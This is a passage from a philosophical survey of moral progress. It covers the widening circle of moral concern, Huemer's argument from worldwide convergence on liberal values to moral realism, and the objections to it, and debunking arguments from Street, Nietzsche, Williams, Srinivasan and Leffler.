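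There is some evidence of a similar change among ordinary people. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Firearms United's short second-hand summary of Eisner's research, reports that the fall in homicide between 1630 and 1800 did not match improvements in policing, courts or the economy. It attributes the fall mainly to people becoming more reluctant to fight in public. By contrast, Buchanan and Powell describe how a violent code of honour persisted in the American South. Many early settlers there came from herding communities, where men deterred thieves by answering insults with violence, and the code lasted into the twentieth century, long after the original need had gone. Its persistence suggests that policing alone does not determine values.

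Attitudes to war have changed too. Huemer quotes the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote in 1891 that war could purify people as well as degrade them, and cites similar praise from Nietzsche and the novelist Émile Zola. Few admired writers would say this now. Still, striking quotations are easy to pick, and a fair comparison would need to measure moral language systematically over time.

None of this shows that people care about a wider circle of others. A man who no longer kills over an insult may value his enemy's life more, or he may mind insults less. Both are changes in values, but only the first is the widening of concern that Singer describes.

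### Farmed animals, gods and ancestors

Farmed animals complicate the claim that cruelty has declined. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. That is roughly ten times as many as in 1961, while the human population has less than tripled. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that people also killed between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish in 2019. A large share of these animals live in crowded conditions.

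Singer argues that the circle should include every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He thinks similar pains should count equally, though a mouse and a human needn't always get the same treatment. In 1981 he thought this widening was only just beginning. Buchanan and Powell find the progress since then especially encouraging, because animals can't campaign for themselves. Some laws have improved. For example, the European Union's ban on the barest battery cages for hens took full effect in 2012.

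It may be partly true that values have improved while behaviour has lagged behind, but a value that people will hardly ever give anything up for is a weak one. The luxury-good theory also faces a problem, since the prosperity that is supposed to make wider concern possible has also let people buy more meat. Concern for animals isn't new, either. In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the killing of animals and announced that he had provided medical treatment for them. Buchanan and Powell suggest that Asian traditions of vegetarianism may have aimed at escaping the cycle of rebirth rather than protecting animals for their own sake. That explanation fits Ashoka's medical care less well than his limits on slaughter.

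The essayist Gwern Branwen raises a different objection in *The Narrowing Circle*. He argues that histories of moral progress list the beings that people have begun to care about but leave out those they have stopped caring about, such as gods and ancestors. For much of history, people in many societies fed their dead, asked their advice and feared offending them. Few people in modern Western countries do. If we count only the additions, the circle of moral concern will seem to have expanded whether or not it has.

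Loss of belief explains much of the change in the case of gods, as Lewis thought it did with witches. People who no longer think a god exists have no reason to worry about offending it.

Ancestors are harder to explain away, because nobody doubts they existed. Singer retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus, in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what would make them burn the bodies, and they begged him not to mention anything so horrible. Both peoples thought they owed the dead a great deal, although they disagreed about what they owed.

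Some of the decline in concern for the dead also comes from changed beliefs, since people who think the dead are watching have more reason to please them. But people can believe that death is the end and still feel bound by a promise to a dying parent. By Singer's standard, the dead have no interests to consider, just as trees and mountains have none. If Singer is right, dropping ancestors from the moral circle corrected a mistake. Someone who thinks the dead can still be wronged would call it a loss, and counting who is in the circle can't settle which view is right.

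## Worldwide convergence on liberal values as evidence of moral truth

People who disagree about which beings matter can still agree that moral attitudes in many countries have grown more alike. The philosopher Michael Huemer uses this convergence to argue for moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he proposes that so many societies came to hold liberal values because those values are correct. He doesn't have to assume that modern values are better than older ones, so his argument may avoid the circularity problem.

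Huemer uses "liberal values" to mean the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence, which is much broader than any party's programme. He thinks these commitments belong together. He contrasts them with "schliberalism", an invented view which holds that foetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that people may break their promises. These claims are unrelated, which makes schliberalism a less promising candidate for the moral truth.

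### From convergence to truth

Huemer's argument is an inference to the best explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to war, murder, torture, execution, slavery, women's suffrage, racial segregation, democracy and empire all moved in a liberal direction.
2. These changes fit together, continued for centuries and reached nearly every society.
3. Explaining each issue and each country separately would make this pattern a huge coincidence.
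4. The pattern is what we should expect if liberal values are correct and people can gradually come to know moral truths.
5. No other explanation does as well, so liberal values are probably correct.

Some of Huemer's evidence is political. By modern standards the world had no real democracies in 1800, but by 2010 about half of all countries were democratic. Alexander and Peter became "the Great" largely by winning wars of conquest, for which many people today would call them criminals. Huemer suspects Genghis Khan would have killed anyone who tried Gandhi's methods on him, and thinks Britain gave up its empire because the British had more of a conscience. But Britain was also close to bankruptcy when it left India in 1947.

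The third step depends on how much local explanations leave unexplained. Abraham Lincoln fought the American Civil War to preserve the Union, and he freed most of the slaves partly because it would help him win. That explains why American slavery ended when it did, but not why every other country abolished slavery too. Slavery may have suited farming economies better than industrial ones, but Huemer objects that this would not explain why women's suffrage gained support and torture lost it in the same period. He also rejects genetic evolution as an explanation because it is far too slow.

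For the fourth step, he compares morality with science. According to one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. In an Iroquois story, the land formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that the Earth formed from a cloud of gas and dust about 4.5 billion years ago. So early disagreement doesn't show that a subject has no truths to discover, and if there are such truths, we would expect views to converge later.

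However, societies also converge on things that aren't true or false. Nearly every country has officially adopted the metric system, mainly because it is convenient to use the same units as everyone else, but nobody concludes that the metre is the correct unit of length. Agreement on the age of the Earth is different because anyone who doubts the accepted figure can check it by measuring radioactive decay in meteorites. Huemer's argument depends on liberal values having spread more because people could discover whether they were correct than because sharing them was convenient.

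### How a moral truth could explain a reform

Huemer accepts that the injustice of slavery can't physically affect anyone's brain, but says that a moral truth can explain an event by making it predictable, without causing it. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is seriously unjust, then people will probably come to see that it is. They also tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust, so abolition was likely. He adds that numbers don't cause anything either, yet mathematicians reliably discover truths about them.

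Huemer attributes the tendency towards accuracy to reformers, people who are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes, though rarely all. In 1689 John Locke argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists, because he thought oaths couldn't bind them. Once people had got used to tolerating other faiths, a later generation could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, since they tend to reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders.

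The eugenics movement is a difficult case for Huemer's account. In the early twentieth century, many eminent scientists and professors promoted eugenics as an enlightened reform. More than thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. Later reformers discredited the movement, as Huemer would expect, but its promoters' education and influence had helped the mistake spread. His account therefore depends on better arguments winning in the end, and Rehren and Blunden doubt that anyone has yet shown that moral reasoning is a cause of moral progress.

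The timing of moral change is also hard for Huemer to explain. Sauer points out that humans have been able to reason for a very long time, and that influential people argued against bias long before the last three centuries. Historians of science can attribute the rapid growth in knowledge of nature after 1600 to telescopes, controlled experiments and societies that published results. Huemer's small steps explain why moral change might be slow, but not why so much of it came so late. He could appeal to printing and mass literacy, which let more people hear good arguments, but these also spread propaganda.

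### How many independent cases are there?

A coincidence needs a special explanation only if the events are independent, and Hopster argues that these were not. Slavery in the Americas was a racist institution, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism were bound to affect each other. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality in the United States both appealed to rights and learned from each other, even when they didn't support each other's cause.

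How surprising the pattern is depends heavily on whether the issues moved independently. Suppose each of Huemer's nine issues had been equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction. The chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512 if they moved independently, but 1 in 8 if they formed three groups that each moved as one.

Countries aren't independent cases either. Hopster notes that the American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and that India's independence movement inspired many others. He also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which governments negotiated at the United Nations. Forty-eight countries voted for it and none against, but Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six communist members abstained. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Conquest further reduces the number of independent cases.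 In 1833 the British Parliament outlawed slavery in Jamaica, Barbados, Mauritius and the Cape with a single act, so a list of abolition dates by country may count that decision several times.

In a simple model of copying, every society closes a fifth of the gap between its own values and the world average in each generation. After eight generations, or about two centuries, only 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent, of the original gap remains. But the average itself could move in any direction, so copying can explain why societies agree but not why they agree on liberal values in particular. Hopster accepts this limit and looks to shared causes to explain the direction.

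Skeptics can offer several explanations for the convergence that don't depend on moral truth. Many societies grew richer, healthier and better educated at about the same time, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued against Huemer that wealth may explain much of the trend. Industrial economies offered wage labour as an alternative to slave labour. Trade and migration brought people of different ethnic groups into regular contact, so they needed rules that both sides could accept. Nazi rule discredited racism in Europe, and the collapse of the Soviet Union later removed the main rival to liberal democracy.

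Hopster presents all of these as alternatives to moral truth, but some of them could still involve responding to reasons. If the winners of a war impose their values, the result depends on who won, and the same sort of pressure would have spread very different values had Germany won the Second World War. People who turned against racism because they had seen where it led, by contrast, were learning from evidence, and they might not have changed their minds if Nazi rule had been harmless. Both imposition and learning occurred after 1945, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

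Astronomers' agreement is good evidence even though they aren't independent of each other. Those in Venezuela and Japan learn from much the same textbooks, but they can check what they learn. People sometimes seem to have checked liberal values too. Anti-colonial movements used the principle of equality to argue against the empires that professed it. India's 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote, although Britain had never let more than a minority of Indians vote.

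But people also kept illiberal rules that came from outside. The Indian Penal Code of 1860, which British officials drafted, banned "carnal intercourse against the order of nature", and the British introduced similar laws in many other colonies. Several of those countries kept the ban long after England legalised sex between men in 1967. So when a value outlasts the empire that brought it, we can't conclude that anyone has examined it.

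### Self-interest and empathy

Huemer assumes that values would diverge if there were no moral truth. Cofnas (2019) argues in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that they would converge anyway, because almost nobody likes being bullied. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that nomadic hunter-gatherers everywhere share the meat of large animals and prevent any man from giving orders to the others. Farming brought bigger populations and armies, and hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed their more equal neighbours. Since then, people at the bottom have wanted better treatment and pressed for it whenever they had the power.

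Cofnas thinks self-interest also explains how demands for equality spread. In Massachusetts an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a reading of the state's 1780 constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France Olympe de Gouges answered the revolution's declaration of the rights of man with one for women. But in 1793 the revolutionaries banned women's political clubs, and they executed her during the Terror. Cofnas asks why, if the revolutionaries had recognised a truth about equality, they didn't apply it to slaves and women from the start.

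Locke's failure to tolerate atheists suggests an answer, since Huemer expects reformers to see only part of the truth. Freeman's case is also only partly an example of self-interest. She had an obvious interest in winning, but the court had little to gain by freeing her, and Cofnas supposes that it listened because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement. Self-interest more easily explains why people demand better treatment than why others grant it.

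Cofnas uses empathy to explain why others grant it. When states suppress violence, people encounter less of it and become more sensitive to what remains. Crowds in Europe once watched criminals burn alive. Later they watched hangings, then officials moved the hangings indoors, and eventually many countries abolished the death penalty. People can also sympathize with those who have no power. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy for slaves, and Cofnas thinks it turned many readers against slavery.

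Cofnas also gives a recent example of violence falling without a change in values. The American murder rate has dropped by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder much more now. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for frequent warfare, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies. Men like him may have wanted peace as much as anyone else does but lacked only a government that could enforce it.

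Cofnas denies that either force tracks moral truth. He argues that rulers promote moral ideas that serve rulers, their subjects promote the opposite, and the side with more influence prevails. He thinks natural selection fully explains why we have empathy. He concludes that convergence can't favour realism if anti-realists have equally good reason to expect it, though he doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

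### How long, and how deep?

Huemer says the liberal trend has been under way for millennia and can't easily think of any issue on which attitudes went the other way. But Cofnas's history, if correct, includes a large exception, because most of humanity moved from the rough equality of hunter-gatherer men to hierarchy and stayed there for thousands of years. Slavery didn't decline steadily either. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, many of them for European countries where slavery had largely died out at home. The spread of democracy has also stalled. The V-Dem research institute counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024.

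A few reversals wouldn't refute Huemer, just as the Soviet Union's long official rejection of genetics doesn't show that biology makes no progress. A realist can say that prejudice clouded the Nazis' judgement. But if every liberal change counts as insight and every illiberal one as prejudice, no history could count against the theory. It is safer to claim a trend over two or three centuries than over millennia. That is still a long time, but wealth, literacy and European power also grew fastest in that period.

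The extent of agreement today depends on how one interprets "liberal". Huemer's definition includes opposition to *gratuitous* violence, but hardly anyone has ever favoured violence they thought pointless. A medieval judge who tortured suspects believed he needed their confessions. On a loose reading, he already shared this part of the definition, so there was little to converge on. A stricter reading would rule out particular practices, such as the death penalty, but many people still support them. Surveys also suggest that countries have moved further apart on some moral questions since the 1980s.

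Agreement can also be merely formal. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, but exempted itself from any terms that conflict with Islamic law. Even so, a government that pretends to accept equality is responding to an expectation that hardly any government faced in 1700.

Cofnas finds much more agreement about how a society should treat its own members than about how it should treat outsiders. He reports that the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 poll of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the country spent too much on it and 6 per cent too little. Even if concern for foreigners is the next small step, as Huemer could argue, it is odd that people discovering the moral equality of all persons would have got so much further with those who share their government.

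Sauer thinks there was never much basic moral disagreement for societies to overcome, since people nearly everywhere share the same fundamental values. He thinks that if realism were true, we should expect more disagreement than we find, because objective facts are often hard to discover. This weakens the comparison with astronomy, but some convergence still needs explaining. Aristotle and a nineteenth-century abolitionist may both have valued fairness, yet Aristotle thought a war to capture slaves could be just, and almost everyone now agrees with the abolitionist.

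### Moral facts made of interests or well-being

Cofnas's explanation is a problem for realism only if moral facts are separate from facts about people's interests. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that this explanation defeats Huemer's argument for "robust" realism, on which moral facts are independent of what anyone wants and are not part of the natural world. But Arvan points to a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, in which moral facts are facts about what serves people's own ends in the long run. If that tradition is correct, people who found that oppression leads to revolt and leaves nobody safe were discovering moral facts.

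Philosophers in this tradition explain in different ways why self-interest should favour liberal values. David Gauthier argues that when resources are scarce, people do better by trading than by fighting, but markets also harm bystanders, for example through pollution. Everyone therefore has an interest in an agreement that limits this harm, and people will freely accept only terms that treat them fairly. In Peter Vanderschraaf's models, people learn from repeated bargaining, and their conventions tend to cluster around equal shares. Arvan argues that nobody knows what they will need later in life, so it is prudent to avoid the risks of cheating and violence. He thinks historians could test these theories because they involve different mechanisms.

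Arvan's view may not count as realism. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, realism requires that moral principles not depend on anyone's attitudes, but Arvan's moral facts depend on what people want. A more serious problem is that oppression sometimes benefits the oppressor. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders profited from it all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone in all circumstances. The problem is even worse for a group too weak ever to take revenge, since its oppressors might never have a self-interested reason to stop.

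In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Luco avoids this problem by treating moral facts as natural facts about what would impartially promote the well-being of people in a social dilemma. In such a dilemma, everyone gains by cooperating but each person is tempted not to. Suppose farmers share a well that will run dry unless they all limit what they take. Whether a rule would keep the well full and serve all of them is an ordinary fact, and it can affect what happens because a bad rule leaves some of them thirsty and angry. On this view, moral facts can help cause reforms, unlike the moral facts Huemer describes.

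Arvan objects that such facts describe what promotes well-being but don't explain why anyone ought to promote it. He argues that Luco must either add a robust moral fact or fall back on self-interest. Other naturalists would reply that promoting well-being is what "ought" means in morality. Historical evidence can't settle that dispute, since both sides would expect the thirsty farmers to complain. In *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, Leffler (2024) argues that moral progress counts against robust realism, because a good explanation of it is unlikely to accommodate moral facts outside the natural world.

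### What convergence shows without moral realism

Someone who gives up moral realism can't say that liberal values spread because they are true, but can still ask whether the societies that converged were responding to reasons. Convergence is weak evidence that they were, because it rules out each society having followed its own random walk. But societies could also have converged by drifting together, or because wealth or military victory pushed them in the same direction.

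Self-interest is a more complicated case. A slave's suffering is both a reason to end slavery and a motive for the slave to rebel, so change driven by rebellion does respond to a reason. But it responds more strongly to people who can cause trouble than to people who suffer equally but can't. To separate the influence of reasons from that of power, we can look at groups with a strong complaint and no means of pressing it.

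Children don't vote and have never threatened a revolution, yet in 1979 Sweden banned parents from hitting them, and more than sixty countries have since done the same. Adults held all the power and the laws restricted them, so children's self-interest can't explain the bans. Sympathy probably played a part, as did research on the harm that hitting does. Later countries may have copied earlier ones, but Sweden had no other country's ban to copy. Farmed hens can't campaign for themselves either, and most countries still allow farmers to keep them in cages. People may have been more willing to protect children because all adults were once children and most love some children.

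## Whether the origins of a moral belief discredit it

Suppose Cofnas is right that people came to believe in equality because nobody likes being bullied and most people feel some sympathy for victims. The belief could still be true, but people who learn why they hold it may wonder whether they ever had a good reason to. Debunking arguments rest on the principle that a belief loses its justification if what caused it has no connection with whether it is true.

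Such arguments go back at least to the Greek poet Xenophanes, born in the sixth century BCE. He observed that people imagine gods who look like people, and thought that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that the gods might still look human. Inferring that a belief is false merely from where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. But Xenophanes' remark does seem to weaken the Greeks' grounds for believing that their gods looked human.

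### The form of the argument

Put a little more carefully, the argument runs:

1. A certain process caused people to hold the belief.
2. That process doesn't tend to produce true beliefs on the subject.
3. So the belief isn't justified, unless people have other evidence for it.

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, an example Queloz (2023) discusses in *Debunking Concepts*. If you found out that all your beliefs about Napoleon came from such a pill, you should stop relying on them until you had independent evidence, but you shouldn't conclude that Napoleon never lived.

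In evolutionary versions of the argument, the cause of the belief is natural selection, while in historical versions it is something more local, such as a religion, an upbringing or the interests of a class. Evolution better explains beliefs that people hold nearly everywhere, such as that parents should look after their children. Debunking a belief that hardly anyone held in 1700 requires a cause that was missing or weaker then.

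### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known evolutionary version is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street begins with judgements that people make in most cultures: that we have reason to do what keeps us alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. People could in principle have believed the opposite. But creatures who took the danger of an act as a reason to do it would have tended to die early, and creatures who thought they should attack their offspring would soon have had no descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed or fed them, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than language.

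Street uses this history to argue against realism about value, the view that some truths about value don't depend on people's attitudes, even the attitudes they would have after reflection. Realists have to say whether natural selection had anything to do with these truths.

Suppose the evolutionary forces that shaped our judgements about value had nothing to do with the truths about value that realists believe in. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck. Most of our judgements about value would then probably be wrong, which few realists want to accept.

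Street thinks it is bad science to suppose instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children did feed them, and more of those children survived. This explains why the feeling spread, and it doesn't assume that the feeling was correct.

Street concludes that realism is false, not that nothing matters. If what is valuable depends on what people would value on reflection, it is no surprise that creatures who evolved to value their children are right to do so.

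Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral facts all fail. Others think no tracking was necessary. According to Leffler, David Enoch proposes that survival really is good, so evolution led us roughly in the right direction by making us value whatever helps us survive. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists no new reason to doubt what they know, whether or not pleasure is usually good. If it is, evolution led us to value something that is usually good. If it isn't, realists should accept that we are badly mistaken.

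Enoch relies on a moral claim to defend our ability to make moral claims. Realists can reply that people also have to use their eyes to check whether eyesight is reliable. But an eye test can reveal poor eyesight, while it is hard to see how someone who assumes that survival is good could discover that evolution had misled them about this.

### Why genes can't explain a change in sixty years

According to Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. The ratio of approval to disapproval rose about 376-fold, from 4:96 to 94:6, in at most three generations. If children had simply inherited their parents' view, through genes or in some other way, approving parents would have needed about seven times as many surviving children as disapproving ones in every generation to produce that change. Nothing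 like this happened, so people must have changed their minds or learned their views from someone other than their parents.

Street can accept this. She thinks people inherit only the more basic tendencies behind judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you", not the complete judgements. Leffler replies that tendencies this broad could have led to many different moralities, so they don't explain why people now hold the particular moral views they do. He compares this explanation to saying that we have our moral views because life once appeared on Earth.

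In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer argues that an evolutionary sceptic has only three ways to account for liberal values:

- **Liberal values help people reproduce.** Then it is odd that they spread only in the last few centuries, when humans had already existed for some 200,000 years.
- **They don't help people reproduce.** Then natural selection may explain why most people in the past were illiberal, but it can't explain why people are liberal now.
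- **They help people reproduce only in modern conditions.** Then liberals should recently have had many more children than their opponents, and there is no sign that racists in the 1960s were dying out for lack of offspring.

Buchanan and Powell's theory avoids the third problem, since safety can make people more open to outsiders without changing their genes. But then safety explains why values changed, so a sceptic who wants to debunk a recent belief has to find its cause in society and show that this cause is a poor guide to the truth.

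### Does debunking leave only liberal values?

Huemer readily accepts that liberal values don't help people reproduce, because he thinks earlier values are discredited by their origins in evolution and culture. Groups that taught loyalty tended to outlast groups that didn't, which would explain why people thought their own group superior and its conquests glorious. Before reliable contraception, a man with an unfaithful wife might spend years raising another man's child, which would explain why men came to regard a wife's adultery as a terrible crime. But liberal values seem to go against what our genes and traditions would lead us to think, so Huemer concludes that they look like the result of rational reflection.

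But a value can go against human nature without being correct. The Shakers, an American religious movement, gave up sex altogether, despite the evolved desire for it. Religious conservatives could also turn this argument against liberals. Huemer lists the idea that promiscuity is good for men among our evolved biases, so conservatives could say that chastity overcomes our biology and that the sexual revolution gave in to it.

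Liberal values also draw on evolved feelings. Street lists admiration for altruists among the judgements that natural selection encouraged, and a campaign against cruelty would fail among people who felt no sympathy. Huemer cites a study of twins which found that genetic differences account for about half the variation in people's political views, and this applies to liberals as much as to conservatives. He also lists among apparent biases the idea that one's own children matter more than other people, which few liberals would give up.

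Selective debunking therefore achieves less than Huemer hopes. It does weaken the argument that the older values must be right because so many societies held them, since loyalty to one's own group would have spread whether or not it was right. But to show that liberal values are any better founded, he needs evidence that they came from a better process, not just that they don't look like biases.

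Singer also uses debunking selectively. According to *Genealogy beyond Debunking* (Prescott-Couch, 2023), Singer suggests that people may hold their views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia only because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. But Christians also taught that all people are equal before God, which may be one reason so many people find Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests plausible. If a Christian origin discredits those views, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit belief in equal consideration.

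### Nietzsche on equality and pity

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that belief in equality grew out of resentment. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he describes an ancient ruling class who called themselves "good", meaning strong and noble, and called everyone else "bad", meaning common. Priests who resented these masters but couldn't defeat them reversed the judgement. They called the masters evil and treated weakness as a virtue, describing timidity as humility and the inability to take revenge as a choice not to. The idea appealed to the masses because it let them look down on people who had power over them. Nietzsche believed that modern Europeans had inherited this "slave morality", with its emphasis on equality and compassion.

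Prescott-Couch thinks that Nietzsche was mainly asking whether the priests' values are good for people or hold back the most exceptional of them. Nietzsche's account of how those values arose can also be read as a debunking argument, since resentful priests are not an obvious source of moral insight. But Prescott-Couch points out that the masters' morality would do no better. They admired whatever they found in themselves, which is wishful thinking, so the argument gives no reason to prefer their values. Nor can someone complain that the priests missed the moral truth unless there is one, which Nietzsche often seems to deny.

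Nietzsche's history is also vague about who the masters and slaves were and when it happened. His friend Paul Rée gave a more favorable account of morality's origins, in which people came to think well of altruism because it was useful and others praised it. If altruism is good because it benefits society, that process is a fairly reliable way to discover that it is good. Neither man gives the evidence needed to choose between the two accounts.

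Even if Nietzsche was right about the resentment, that origin might not discredit the belief. A slave has an obvious motive for thinking slavery is wrong, but also knows more than the master about what it is like. Srinivasan makes a similar point about workers and black women, whose position may let them notice injustices that other people miss. Anger can distort people's judgement, but it can also make them pay attention to a wrong that comfortable people ignore.

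### Winning without winning the argument

The history of a belief doesn't always discredit it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called a history "vindicatory" if holders of both the earlier and the later view would have reason to see the change as an improvement. His model was physics. Einstein's theory gives almost the same results as Newton's at everyday speeds, so it explains why Newton's worked as well as it did. Followers of Newton also had good reason, by their own standards, to accept Einstein's theory.

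Liberals defeated the defenders of the old European order of kings and nobles, but Williams thought this did not mean that they had won an argument. To do that, they would have needed an aim, such as freedom, that both sides held and agreed liberal ideas served better, and he doubted that there was one.

In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan objects that Williams holds science to an easier test than moral change. Williams compares Einstein with Newton, whose views were fairly close to Einstein's, but compares liberals with their most distant opponents. Some moral changes also pass if the two sides being compared have similar views. Liberals who supported empire, for example, had reason by their own principles to accept the arguments of liberals who opposed it. And science fails too if it is compared with its most distant opponents, because someone who trusts an oracle may have no reason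 by their own standards to switch to physics.

So a history can vindicate one change in moral belief without vindicating a whole outlook. Williams wasn't troubled by the lack of a vindicatory history. He said that the same history formed us and our values, and that we are under an illusion if we think we could choose values from outside history. But a convinced aristocrat could defend aristocratic values in the same way. Srinivasan agrees that we have to start from the values we have, but denies that we have to keep them.

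### If you had been born in 1700

Clare, an imaginary woman born in Bristol in 2000, is certain that slavery is wrong. If she had been born there in 1700, when the city's merchants were buying slaves in Africa, she would very probably have accepted it. Her birth year has nothing to do with whether slavery is wrong, which raises the question of whether she knows that it is or has just picked up the local opinion.

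Clare also believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. In 1700 she would probably have said about 6,000 years, and she can't explain how anyone worked out the modern figure. Huemer argues that people like her still know the Earth's age, because their society found it by a reliable method. He thinks they know that slavery is wrong in the same way. The comparison shows that Clare can know something she would have got wrong in another century. But nobody seriously disputes the geologists' method, while people do dispute whether societies turned against slavery by any reliable method.

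A debunker might say that Clare's method is to believe whatever her society teaches, which could easily have led her to the opposite view. She could answer that her method is to consider what slavery does to people and what former slaves wrote about it, and that her imaginary twin in 1700 didn't do this. Srinivasan argues that there is no neutral way to decide which description is right. Clare's belief was a lucky guess on the debunker's description but not on her own, so in choosing a description, each assumes what they are trying to prove.

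This is a good reply to someone who argues only from Clare's date of birth, but the two descriptions imply different behavior. If Clare has only absorbed the local opinion, she should have little to say when asked why slavery is wrong, and should change her view if the people around her change theirs.

What Clare's twin would have known also matters. Perhaps the twin had never heard a slave describe the voyage, and would have been horrified if she had. Srinivasan gives the example of William Paley, who died in 1805 believing that God had designed each species. He would probably have changed his mind if he had lived to read Darwin. If Clare's twin was like Paley, she and Clare differ because Clare has more evidence, and that gives Clare no reason to doubt her own view.

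Or perhaps her twin was a slave trader's daughter who knew exactly what happened on the ships and didn't mind. Clare may then have no argument that would persuade her twin, and has to say that she was lucky to grow up with better values. Srinivasan describes externalism, on which Clare can still know that slavery is wrong if the way she came to believe it is in fact reliable. The trader's daughter could say the same about her own view. She would be wrong, but she could not tell that from anything in her own mind. So on externalism, the origins of Clare's belief needn't undermine her knowledge, but the position is little help if she has begun to doubt that she has it.

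For a rough calculation, suppose Clare considers only the fact that her society condemns slavery, and starts at even odds that the better arguments are against it. If her society would have been just as likely to condemn slavery had the better arguments favoured it, the condemnation is no evidence and she should stay at 50 per cent. If her society was three times as likely to condemn slavery if the better arguments were against it, she should move to 75 per cent. Either way, the history of her belief gives her no reason to think that slavery is acceptable.

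Being born in that period did not determine anyone's beliefs either. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, appealing to the Golden Rule.

In *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, Smyth (2020) thinks it very unlikely that most people today oppose slavery because they worked out for themselves that it is wrong. He compares the belief that nobody should dominate anyone else to Einstein's claim that time can slow down, since both are recent and would have seemed bizarre to most people in history. Philosophers of science responded to this kind of problem by studying how groups of researchers share and check results, and Smyth wants moral philosophers to study the social history of values in the same way. He argues that this history supports emancipatory values, though he calls his own account of it tentative.

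### The contingentist challenge

Leffler turns the influence of culture into a new argument against non-naturalism, the kind of realism that Huemer defends, on which we know some moral facts by intuition although they don't cause anything. This "contingentist challenge" runs roughly as follows:

1. Contingent influences have shaped our moral attitudes to a large extent.
2. Either these influences are connected with the non-natural moral facts or they aren't.
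3. If they aren't, our attitudes have almost certainly missed those facts.
4. If they are, they must tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include this.
5. So we don't know the non-natural moral facts.
6. If we don't know them, non-naturalism is false.

Leffler uses "contingent" to mean that an influence isn't a reliable guide to such facts, rather than that it could easily have been absent. Prejudice and a wish to agree with one's friends are contingent in this sense.

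The argument has the same structure as Street's but avoids two of her difficulties. It can explain rapid change, because culture changes quickly. It also blocks Enoch's reply that, because humans share one evolutionary history, a single fact, such as the goodness of survival, might link what they evolved to value with what is valuable. Almost any moral view can become fashionable somewhere, and it is hard to imagine one fact that would keep all these fashions close to the truth.

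Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Leffler compares Huemer's explanation of moral progress with the hypothesis that trade makes war less likely by leading people in different countries to think better of each other. Researchers can test this hypothesis by checking whether peace follows trade. Huemer's theory doesn't predict when or where anyone will intuit a moral truth, and it relies on facts and abilities that social scientists otherwise do without. Huemer could reply that his theory does predict that the side with better arguments will tend to win. But people who think that moral facts are natural, or depend on our attitudes, can make the same prediction, so it wouldn't favour his view over theirs.

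Non-naturalists can also reply that public argument is a fairly reliable guide to moral truth, in which case it isn't "contingent" in Leffler's sense. Or they could reject the last step, since there might be moral facts that nobody knows, though most of them would be reluctant to accept that. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it gives Clare no reason for doubt, because Leffler assumes that abolition was progress and that we have moral knowledge. He is arguing about what sort of fact the wrongness of slavery is.

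### Does the argument prove too much?

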